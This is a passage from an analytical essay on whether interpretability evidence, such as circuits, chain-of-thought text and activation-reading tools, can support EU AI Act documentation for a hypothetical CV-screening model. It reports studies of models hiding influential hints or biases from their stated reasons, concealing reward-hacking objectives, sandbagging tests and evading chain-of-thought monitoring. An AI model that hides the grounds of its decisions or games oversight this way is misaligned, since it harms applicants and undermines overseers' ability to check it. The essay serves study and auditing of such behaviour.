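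Their proposal is still useful. For the Mary and John circuit, they list three assumptions: the circuit contains every route the model uses for the task, patching doesn't activate parallel routes, and the difference between the two names' scores captures the behaviour. The backup heads show that disabling components can activate other routes, so a reader who saw the second assumption in a file would know to ask about it.

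Disclosure of this kind lets a second analyst repeat the work with a different metric, search order or set of prompts, and report whether the statement in the file still holds. It can't make the evidence favour one circuit over another.

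## Reasons that a language model writes about itself

An engineer needs hours to trace a circuit, but the screening model will write a reason for any rejection in seconds. A company that uses the model may be tempted to log what it writes, such as "no leadership experience", as the reason for the decision. Researchers do something similar. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reports that about a quarter of the papers it surveyed present a model's written reasoning as a way of making the model interpretable. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

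### Writing as part of the computation

A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Each token passes through the same fixed number of layers, but the model's output becomes part of its input, so later steps can use results it has already written down.

Suppose a job requires eight years of experience, and a CV lists jobs from 2012 to 2015 and from 2016 to 2022. The model writes "3 + 6 = 9 years", then "meets the requirement", then "Invite". An analyst can change the 9 to a 5 and let the model continue. If it now writes "Reject", the recommendation depended on that number. But when the model produces its recommendation, it can also attend directly to every word of the CV, including the applicant's name. The name can therefore affect the recommendation too, even if it appears nowhere in the written reasoning.

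If the model writes "Reject" before it writes the reason, the written reason also can't have influenced the recommendation. The reason may still be accurate, because the same internal computation could produce both. But it can also be inaccurate, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku described a method for adding 36 and 59 that differed from the one it had used.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways a chain of thought can misrepresent the model's computation, each with its own test.

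| What goes wrong | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer first, and the text justifies it afterwards | Plant something that changes the answer and look for it in the text |
| The model needs to write the text, but the words don't describe what it computes | Alter or delete parts of the text and see whether the answer suffers |
| The exact choice of words carries hidden information | Reword the text without changing its meaning and see whether performance drops |

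### Hint experiments

The first test has the longest record. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their written reasoning didn't mention it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hints on two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

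In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the experiment to 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, and then again with each of six hints in the prompt that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 cases, the hint made the model switch to the suggested answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The table shows five of the models.

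| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint (AI judge) | Related keywords in the reasoning | Related keywords in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

Young takes the gap between the last two columns as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that final answers to multiple-choice questions tend to be short. Either way, a company that logged only GPT-OSS-120B's final answers would have found no sign of the hints that had changed them.

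The share of hints acknowledged in the reasoning also varied with the kind of hint. It was 79.4% for hints from a supposedly stolen answer key, 53.9% for those from the professor, and 35.5% for those about an earlier answer.

These percentages depend heavily on the judge. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of AI judges, gave an overall rate of 82.6% on the same texts. For the professor hint it gave 97.3%, probably because any mention of the professor counted. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by this method and seventh by the other. DeepSeek-R1's 74.8% is also nearly double the figure from 2025, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Faithfulness scores from different studies therefore can't be compared. Even so, by the stricter judge, every model left out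 the hint in at least a tenth of the cases.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that omitting a hint doesn't prove the reasoning is unfaithful, since nobody should expect a network's computation to translate neatly into a step-by-step story. This is a fair defence of the text as a partial account, but it doesn't justify the company's log, because a recorded reason is supposed to include whatever decided the case, and in these experiments the omitted hint had changed the answer.

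Planted hints are artificial and may make unfaithful reasoning look more common than it is. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) also found it on prompts without planted hints, but at fairly low rates.

### Sex, race and religion in hiring and lending

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for factors that change a language model's hiring, lending and admissions decisions without appearing in its stated reasons. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that had identical finances but differed in one sentence about the applicant's religion. It gave the debt-to-income ratio as its reason for rejecting one, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation cited religion.

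A single pair like this could be a fluke, so the researchers automated the comparison. An AI model reads a few applications and proposes attributes that might matter. For each attribute, a program writes two versions of many applications, one with the attribute and one without, and the model under test decides on both. Only the pairs with different decisions carry information. If the model accepts only the first version in $n_+$ of $n$ pairs and only the second in $n_-$, the effect is

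$$\Delta = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{n}$$

Suppose the screening model invites only the woman in 70 of 1,000 pairs and only the man in 40. A gap that large, 3 percentage points, would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time. But testing 50 attributes would probably produce some flukes, so Arcuschin and colleagues divide the usual 5% limit by the number of attributes. The limit here becomes 0.1%, and this result would not count. They also drop any attribute that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of the responses where the decision flipped.

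They applied this to seven models, using 1,336 pairings of CVs and job descriptions for the hiring task. Five models favoured women without citing sex as a reason, and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people. Most effects were between 3 and 5 points. One model, QwQ-32B, also favoured Spanish speakers for a job that didn't require languages. In the lending task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

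If the screening model favored women by 3 percentage points and 100,000 women applied each year, it would invite about 3,000 of them whom it would have turned down had the same CV carried a man's name. Each decision could come with a sensible written reason. Nobody could find the preference by reading the log, because it appears only when someone compares the model's decisions on two versions of the same CV.

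To check the method, the researchers told Gemma 3 27B to apply known biases. The program caught 34 of the 40 biases that the model was told to hide, and correctly set aside all 40 that it stated openly. The program can still miss attributes that the AI model doesn't propose. The rewritten applications may also differ in more than the intended attribute, so the direction of an effect is less certain than its existence. But Karvonen and Marks closed similar gaps by neutralising the models' internal directions for race and gender, so confounding is unlikely to explain all of the effect.

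### Tasks that need written steps

A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model can't do the task without writing it out. For *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot repeated a Google DeepMind experiment on 11 models, using simple hints that stated an answer and complex hints that took a calculation to decode. With simple hints, every model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint more often than it gave that answer when there was no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the difference was never more than about 5 points, because models that used the hint wrote out the decoding.

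METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that for safety work, a model's written reasoning only needs to contain enough for developers to monitor the model, and that it may well contain enough. Monitoring is less demanding than recording reasons because a monitor is valuable if harmful plans often leave some sign in the text, even if the text omits much else. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its monitoring of written reasoning would probably have caught the attack on Hugging Face if the system had been running at the time.

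Explanations can also help people predict a model's behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other AI models tried to predict a model's decisions with and without its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. If predictions were right 70% of the time without explanations, they would be right about 80% of the time with them. The explanations therefore contain real but incomplete information about what the model responds to.

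*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) defines another measure, coverage, as whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. The paper reports that frontier models score highly on difficult benchmarks. High coverage is less reassuring than it sounds, because the two loan decisions about religion might also score well, since a reader could follow either argument to its conclusion.

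When a language model screens a CV, it may need to write down dates to add up years of experience, but it can infer an applicant's sex from a first name without writing anything. Its written reasons are therefore likely to be least reliable about the factors that matter most under discrimination law.

Newer models can also do more without writing. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the UK's AI Security Institute that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved maths problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

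OpenAI disclosed a substantial decrease in how well Astra's written reasoning reveals what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that the company has seen no sign of hidden messages in the text. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect the trend to continue as OpenAI's models become more intelligent. They base this on how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control the content of that reasoning, both of which are imperfect indicators.

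### Tools that put activations into words

Something a model leaves out of its written reasons may still be present in its activations. Researchers can look for it with probes, but only one labelled property at a time. Several newer tools use a language model trained to describe activations in ordinary sentences.

In one design, described in *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers record activations from the model under study and insert them into another model's prompt, in place of special tokens, followed by a question. They train this second model, the oracle, on questions with known answers, such as what text came just before or after the recorded activations. An auditor could then give the oracle activations from the screening model and ask what they represent about the applicant.

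The oracle's answer needs checking. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared such answers with what a model could work out from the original text alone, and for some tasks the activations added nothing. If the oracle states that the applicant is a woman, it may have inferred this from the content of the CV, as any reader could. If the oracle doesn't mention a concept, the concept may still be present in the activations, because *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

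Oracles' answers also come with no measure of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) tested ways to add one, using models that had learned a secret word that never appeared in their output. The best method was to list the possible words in advance and have the oracle score each one. This suits a question about sex or age better than an open search for whatever mattered to a decision.

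Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool that needs no questions with known answers. One model turns an activation $h$ into a description, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, giving $\hat{h}$. Training rewards both for accurate rebuilding, measured against always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

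$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

The finished tools scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect. This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the researchers ran other checks. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected the rebuilding, which suggests that they don't rely on a hidden code. However, a substantial share of their claims about the original text were false, such as references to sources that the text never named. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

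These checks cover only claims about the text, whereas an auditor wants to know about the model's computation. To test claims about the computation, the researchers edited the descriptions. In one test, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number in a prompt that also offered a reward for even numbers. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's activations as it ran. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

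This is good evidence that the description picked up something the model used, but a similar edit to a rhyme worked only about half the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also found explanations that reflected the describing model's own processing rather than the studied model's. Like sparse autoencoders and circuits, the tool is most useful for suggesting what to test, since an auditor who already suspected the reward line could have deleted it to test this.

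### What a log of written reasons proves

A complete log proves which version of the screening model produced a text, from which CV and prompt, and when. It also shows what the recruiter was given. That is enough to catch some errors, such as a stated reason that the applicant has never led a team when the CV describes leading a team of twelve.

The log can also give reason to suspect discrimination, but it can't confirm it. Arcuschin and colleagues found that text from Grok 4.1 Fast often included comments on applicants' likely ethnicity, sometimes as an argument for admission and sometimes as a factor irrelevant to a loan. Someone would have to change the name and rerun the case to learn whether ethnicity had made a difference, even when the text contains no such comment.

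The company may not hold the full reasoning. Davies and Bearman explain that developers have reasons to withhold the raw text, such as the risk that competitors will train models on it. A log might therefore contain only a summary or the reason given in the final answer. Young found far fewer acknowledgements in final answers.

The company also cannot recover the reason for a decision by asking the model again when an applicant exercises the right to an explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different outputs and explanations for the same input, and that asking for an explanation can affect the quality of the answers. The second run is a new computation, and the reason for its output applies only to that run.

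Repeated runs can help test the logged reason, though. The company could run the rejected CV 20 times as it stands and 20 times with leadership experience added. If the model rejects the original 19 times and the edited version 18 times, the lack of leadership experience made little or no difference.

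## False assurance, and audits in which looking inside helped

False assurance is more confidence in a system than the evidence offered for it justifies. A manager may develop it after reading a few hundred sensible reasons in the screening model's log. This can happen without any dishonesty, since every entry can be a true record of what the model wrote, and the engineers who put a circuit or a chart in the file may sincerely believe in it.

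### Evidence that cannot carry the claim

Seth and Sankarapu define a related idea, "fragile assurance". A safety claim is fragile if an independent party can't reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence doesn't support the claim. For example, the provider might state that the screening model ignores age, because changing the date of birth made no difference in 3,000 pairs of CVs. Anyone with access can repeat that test, but the claim is still fragile because the test can't rule out a rare effect or the use of other clues to age.

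Seth and Sankarapu stress that a fragile claim can be true. METR's conclusions about Anthropic are fragile under the first condition because no outsider can repeat the work behind them, but METR may well be right.

Barez and colleagues suggest that false confidence may be the most insidious risk of studying models' internals. They imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports that it found no deception circuit. The circuit could be in the other 70%. If an auditor starts with a probability $p$ that such a circuit exists, and the team has covered a share $c$ of the places where it could be, then

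$$P(\text{circuit} \mid \text{none found}) = \frac{p(1-c)}{1-pc}$$

With $p$ at 10% and $c$ at 30%, the search lowers the probability only to about 7%. Even that figure depends on assuming that the circuit is equally likely to be anywhere and that the team would recognise it. Barez and colleagues also have to assume that someone could measure the 30%, which nobody can do for a large model today.

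Choosing which features to examine by their labels causes a similar problem. In another of their examples, a safety team checks the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the model is safer. But a feature with a harmless label could still contribute to deception. Engineers who checked every feature labelled "female" or "maternity leave" in the screening model could miss one labelled "netball".

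A completed form can reassure people in the same way. The example report from Glassbox, the toolkit that drafts Annex IV files, is marked "COMPLIANT" at the top, though the software has no authority to decide compliance. Lan and colleagues want guidelines for interpretability research to help auditors notice missing essentials, but don't want them used as a definitive test of correctness. They suggest, among other things, checking that a method gives worse results on a scrambled model. If a form asked only whether the provider had run this test, the provider could truthfully tick the box even if the results had stayed the same, which would mean that the method had failed.

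### What explanations do to people's judgement

Human oversight depends on people catching the system's mistakes. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help them do so. In the study, 1,626 people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from an American law school admission test. An AI system about as accurate as people recommended answers, and was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. One group saw the recommendation and the system's confidence in it. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the law questions.

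On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Seeing the system's recommendation and confidence raised this to 89%. When highlights for the recommended answer were added, accuracy was 88%, not significantly different from 89%. Explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on the other tasks either. But on the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

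Average accuracy can hide this effect. The system was right on 42 of the 50 reviews and wrong on 8. If an explanation raised people's accuracy on the 42 from 95% to 97% and lowered it on the 8 from 60% to 50%, they would gain 0.84 correct answers and lose 0.8. Their average would barely change, even though they did worse on the only reviews where a human was needed.

The book reviews were an exception. Explanations there improved accuracy by about 5% when the system was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those mistakes for themselves and learned to rely on the system less. A recruiter with only a CV will rarely get such clear evidence that a rejection was wrong.

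The law questions are closest to the screening model's written reasons. One of the researchers prepared a supporting argument for every answer that needed one, including wrong answers, so readers saw a well-made case for whatever the system recommended. In one version, they also saw an argument for the second-best answer when the system was unsure. Of the people given that version, 63% said the AI's assistance had helped them, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, but their answers were no more accurate. A provider that surveyed recruiters about its explanations could likewise get good ratings even if the explanations did little to improve recruiters' decisions.

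These participants were crowd workers doing short tasks, and specialists might be harder to mislead. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicts income from census data, a printed tutorial, and either SHAP or the charts of a model designed to be readable. The researchers had planted common faults in the data. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age.

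Four of the 11 noticed the problem with age when asked about age and income. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category under three names. Ten saw a problem with using a model today that was trained on 1994 data, but that question didn't depend on reading a chart closely.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. They still leaned towards deploying the model after noticing suspicious things about it, even when the researchers had manipulated the explanations to make no sense. More experienced participants did this less. Nobody in the smaller study worked without a tool, so it doesn't show that the tools made anyone's judgement worse. But including a SHAP chart in a file doesn't guarantee that the engineer who put it there understood it.

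### Looking for a fault that nobody has named

Auditors often have to answer the fifth audit question, whether a forbidden factor is absent, without knowing what the factor might be. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanation methods on this problem. They trained image networks to rely on an irrelevant cue, either a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as flawed if adding the cue switched its prediction more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

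They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a network that identifies dog breeds, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some of the people knew about the possible cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Flawed network, cues unknown | Flawed network, cues known | Sound network, cues unknown | Sound network, cues known |
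|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Scores for named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each explanation helped people who didn't know about the cues somewhat, lowering their median rating of the flawed network from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a provider could easily read it as permission to go ahead. Only people who knew about the cues and had the concept scores tended to reject the flawed network. Concept scores work only for concepts that the analyst has thought to name.

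Heat maps also raised false alarms. They often highlighted the tag in networks that ignored it, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that a network was using it. Heat maps and concept scores were both poor at revealing the blur, even when the analyst knew about it. A preference for a particular writing style in CVs might be similarly hard to detect, because the style would be spread over the whole document, with no single word to highlight.

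*Post hoc Explanations* studies images, and its conclusion is disputed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task and concludes that some may detect unknown cues. Adebayo and colleagues accept that the methods can help confirm that a network relies on a visible cue someone already suspects. This is useful in an investigation, but a provider can't use a clean-looking heat map to show that its network has no such fault.

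### A provider can choose which explanation to file

In all these studies, the people supplying the explanations had no stake in the answer. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers cases where they do. Engineers who debug their own model want an accurate explanation, as does a company that builds a diagnostic tool with the doctors who will use it. But a bank that has refused someone a loan has a reason to give an explanation that is hard to contest, because the applicant may use it to challenge the decision.

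Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model's decision has no single correct explanation that an examiner could look up. The provider chooses the explanation method, its settings and often the comparison data, and also influences the exact shape of the boundary between acceptance and refusal. When they applied four methods to one model's decision about one person, they got four different charts. SHAP attributed a large share of the decision to the first of the 12 inputs, while DiCE, which is based on counterfactuals, ranked the ninth input highest.

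The choice can be worth a lot to a lender. For the network that uses only postcode, switching from the marginal rule to the conditional one halves postcode's share, from −0.35 to −0.175. A lender accused of penalising poor areas would prefer the smaller figure, and could file it without making a single error of arithmetic. (Researchers have also shown that a provider can deliberately make explanations mislead.)

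Bordt and colleagues conclude that these explanations can't achieve the law's aims when interests conflict. They think an examiner can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and that an examiner with enough access to do more should test the decisions directly. They say a society unwilling to give the provider any discretion must forbid such models and require ones that people can read.

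Their argument is convincing for a refusal letter, which the applicant receives once and can't check, but weaker for a technical file. An authority could prescribe the rule and the comparison data before the provider calculates anything, and repeat the calculation afterwards. It also expects to deal with the provider again, and Bordt and colleagues accept that people have more reason to explain truthfully in a lasting relationship. But most providers of high-risk systems check their own files, and an authority may read one only after something has gone wrong.

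Seth and Sankarapu warn that a provider could also influence internal evidence, by training a model to have a tidy circuit, or a direction that a probe can easily read, that has little effect on the model's outputs. They think the strongest objection to their own proposal is that internal evidence could become another form of fragile assurance. They would therefore require agreement between a probe, a patching experiment and a comparison of the model before and after training. If even that evidence isn't reproducible, they think governments should ask developers to prove less.

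### Audits with a planted secret

Some of the best evidence that internal access helps comes from auditing games, in which researchers give a model a hidden fault and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way training rewards models, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

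According to Seth and Sankarapu, the teams with interpretability tools clearly outperformed the team without access to the training data. This is a success for deep access, but it doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed, because training data can reveal a model's objective without anyone examining its activations.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which a single team of investigators tried to identify which of ten models were deliberately doing badly on tests. The models' outputs alone were not enough to identify them. Some internal methods looked promising, but the researchers tried several of them, including sparse autoencoders, only after the game, when they knew the answer. People can't replay a game once they know the answer. The researchers say such games can expose weaknesses in a method but can't give reliable detection rates.

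Sheshadri and colleagues made the game repeatable by replacing the human investigators with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each run ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any was right.

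The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tools didn't look inside the model. One of them, which had a second AI model write varied text openings for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. The five internal tools helped on the models that were easiest to audit, averaging 46.9% against 40.2% for conversation alone. On models trained more robustly against confessing, the internal tools made the agent slightly worse.

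Some models had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation whenever someone mentioned a specific law. In one of the easier versions, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed active features for AI governance and criticism of government. These features led the agent to ask about AI policy, which it would otherwise rarely have thought to do, until it saw that the model opposed regulation of AI in particular. The agent didn't need to look inside the model to find this, since two tools that used only the model's text reached 15 of 16.

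Leads from the tools sometimes misled the agent. On a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, so the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Another internal tool, which changed the model's activations to make it more honest, lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. A provider that included such a confession in its documentation would be reporting a nonexistent fault.

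Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. The agent has to make ten guesses each time, and would do so even if nothing had been planted. An authority would need to know the false alarm rate before it could act on an agent's report.

Other tests with planted secrets have similar limits. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models that had learned to promote a made-up dessert, Lunaria Mousse, or other odd causes. Its method found features that clearly identified the planted objective and were 5 to 22 times as active as in control conversations. But the conversations it analysed already contained the promotion, so a person reading them would probably have noticed it too.

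*Activation Oracles* tested a tool that answers questions about a model's activations. The tool extracted the model's secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. An auditor can use guesses with this accuracy because each one takes little effort to check. But if a provider filed every guess as a finding, about four in five of those findings would be wrong.

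### Leads that someone tests

Outside these games, developers report some internal evidence in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's capabilities and risks. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, cite Anthropic's analysis of internal activations during a 2025 safety audit of Claude as an example of interpretability with a specific and demonstrated use. They think an insight should lead people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that someone should test whether the decision helped. Both conditions are useful for judging any internal analysis in a system card. The developer chooses what goes in the card, but others may be able to check a change that the developer made because of the analysis and measured afterwards.

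It is less clear that internal tools help with faults that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues collected thousands of unexpected behaviours that language models showed on real users' prompts and similar material. In one, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers' program renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30. It had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

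The researchers then gave another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder to read the studied model's activations. None of these tools improved its predictions on either of the two models in the main test. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better settings for the tools.

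The tools' output changed the predictions, but it made them worse about as often as it made them better. It usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, without connecting them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions identified that part of the prompt as the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

This seems to conflict with the auditing games, where the same kinds of tools have helped. One likely reason is that training a model on a single planted behaviour leaves unusually clear traces in its activations, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. Another is that Karvonen and colleagues limited the predictor to reading, because it could have found the answer directly by editing the prompt or the activations. The agent in *AuditBench* could question the model about anything the tools suggested, and it succeeded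 by doing so. The studies differ in both respects, so they don't show which matters more.

The reader of a technical file is in much the same position as the predictor. The file might list a feature for career gaps, with a sensible label and some texts that activate it, but the reader has to guess whether the feature affects who gets rejected. An investigator with access to the screening model would add and remove career gaps in real CVs and count how many recommendations changed. If none did, the investigator would drop the idea after an afternoon's work. If the idea were instead written up as a conclusion, it could stay in the file for ten years.

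Testing a lead is also cheap. Karvonen and colleagues' program runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, and a complete investigation costs one or two dollars. The researchers don't treat its explanations as established, because many are probably partly wrong or omit important causes. They base every score in their study on the measured results of the edits.

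## Technical documentation that claims only what the evidence supports

Measured results and facts from the provider's own records belong in an Annex IV file. The provider can state the system's objective, data and architecture outright because it chose them. It can describe behaviour, such as accuracy for a group or the effect of changing an input, if it gives a measurement. A claim about an internal mechanism also needs a scope (the model version, inputs and method it covers) and a measure of stability (how often other reasonable analyses give the same answer). The provider should leave out any claim that goes beyond the evidence it could have.

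### An entry for the loan network

Suppose the lender retrains the loan network without postcode. The new network has 33 adjustable numbers instead of 41, and at most 37 linear formulas instead of 93. The figures in this entry and the next are invented. Part of the entry could read as follows.

| Annex IV point | Entry | Backing |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a), purpose | Version 2.0 estimates the chance that an applicant will default within two years. | Records |
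| 2(b), general logic | One layer of eight neurons turns income and debt into a score. Training set its 33 numbers to reduce errors on 20,000 loans from 2018 to 2021. | Records |
| 2(b), trade-offs | We removed postcode to reduce the risk of discrimination. This lowered the accuracy figure given under point 3 from 79% to 78%. | Records and measurement |
| 2(b), relevance of the parameters | We take "parameters" to mean inputs. Of 1,000 refused applicants, 240 would pass with 10% more income and 310 with 10% less debt. | Measurement |
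| 3, accuracy | Given one accepted applicant who defaulted and one who did not, the network ranks the defaulter as riskier 78% of the time, or 73% for people under 30. We do not know how refused applicants would have repaid. | Measurement on 5,000 loans from 2023 |
| 3, unintended outcomes | The network refuses 31% of applicants from the poorest fifth of postcodes and 18% from the richest. | Measurement |
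| Appendix | A list of every formula the network can apply, with the incomes and debts it covers. | Exact calculation |

The row on trade-offs follows AESIA, which wants providers to record the reason for a compromise and its consequences. In AESIA's example, the provider of a benefits system accepts slightly more false positives so that the system wrongly excludes fewer families.

The appendix describes the internal computation but needs no stability figure, because any analyst with the weights will get the same list. Since there are only two inputs, the lender could draw the whole decision rule as a chart, with income on one axis, debt on the other, and a line between approvals and refusals. This network is small enough to satisfy even the demanding reading of "general logic".

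### An entry for the screening model

The screening model's provider has more gaps to report in its technical documentation. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) developed a toolkit for preparing such documentation with staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and describe it in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. The toolkit breaks Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the EU AI Act into 94 checklist items and 488 questions, and gives examples of evidence that could answer them. They have not yet tested it empirically, so nobody knows whether it produces better documentation.

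Suppose the provider built its system on a language model with public weights.

| Annex IV point | Entry | Backing |
|---|---|---|
| 2(a), outside components | Version 3.1 uses language model M, released in March 2026, with our prompt 14. We did not train it further. | Records |
| 2(b), general logic | The model reads the advertisement and the CV, then writes a recommendation and a reason. We cannot describe the steps by which it reaches the recommendation. | Records |
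| 2(b), what the system optimises for | The developer trained M to follow instructions, not to predict job performance. We chose prompt 14 because it agreed most often with our recruiters. | Developer's documents and our tests |
| 2(b), relevance of the parameters | We removed one section at a time from 1,000 CVs. Removing work history changed 340 recommendations, education 120 and hobbies 20. | Measurement |
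| 2(d), training data | The developer has not disclosed which data it used. | Developer's documents |
| 2(e), interpreting the output | The written reasons point recruiters to passages they can check. We have not shown that they give the model's actual grounds. | None |
| 3, accuracy | The model agrees with the majority of three recruiters on 81% of 1,200 CVs, and on 74% of the 200 from people who changed careers. | Measurement |

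A model can agree with recruiters and still be inaccurate, since recruiters can share a prejudice. Punzi and colleagues therefore want the provider to record who decided which candidates were best and how subjective that decision was. They mark point 2(d) as not applicable to their example because the provider does no training. "Unknown" would be more accurate, because somebody trained the model and the training data could still explain a failure.

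The provider might also want to write that the model rejects people who seem too junior. Suppose its engineers try to trace 200 rejections and get usable graphs for 50. In 31 of those, suppressing the features for lack of seniority changes the recommendation to "invite". They repeat the analysis with 20 combinations of reasonable settings, and 14 lead to the same features. The provider could report all of this, including the 150 failures. But the statement would fail the filing criterion proposed in *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) at a tolerance of 10%, because 18 of the 20 analyses would have to agree. The provider should therefore leave the statement out of the general logic and test it by editing job titles in real CVs.

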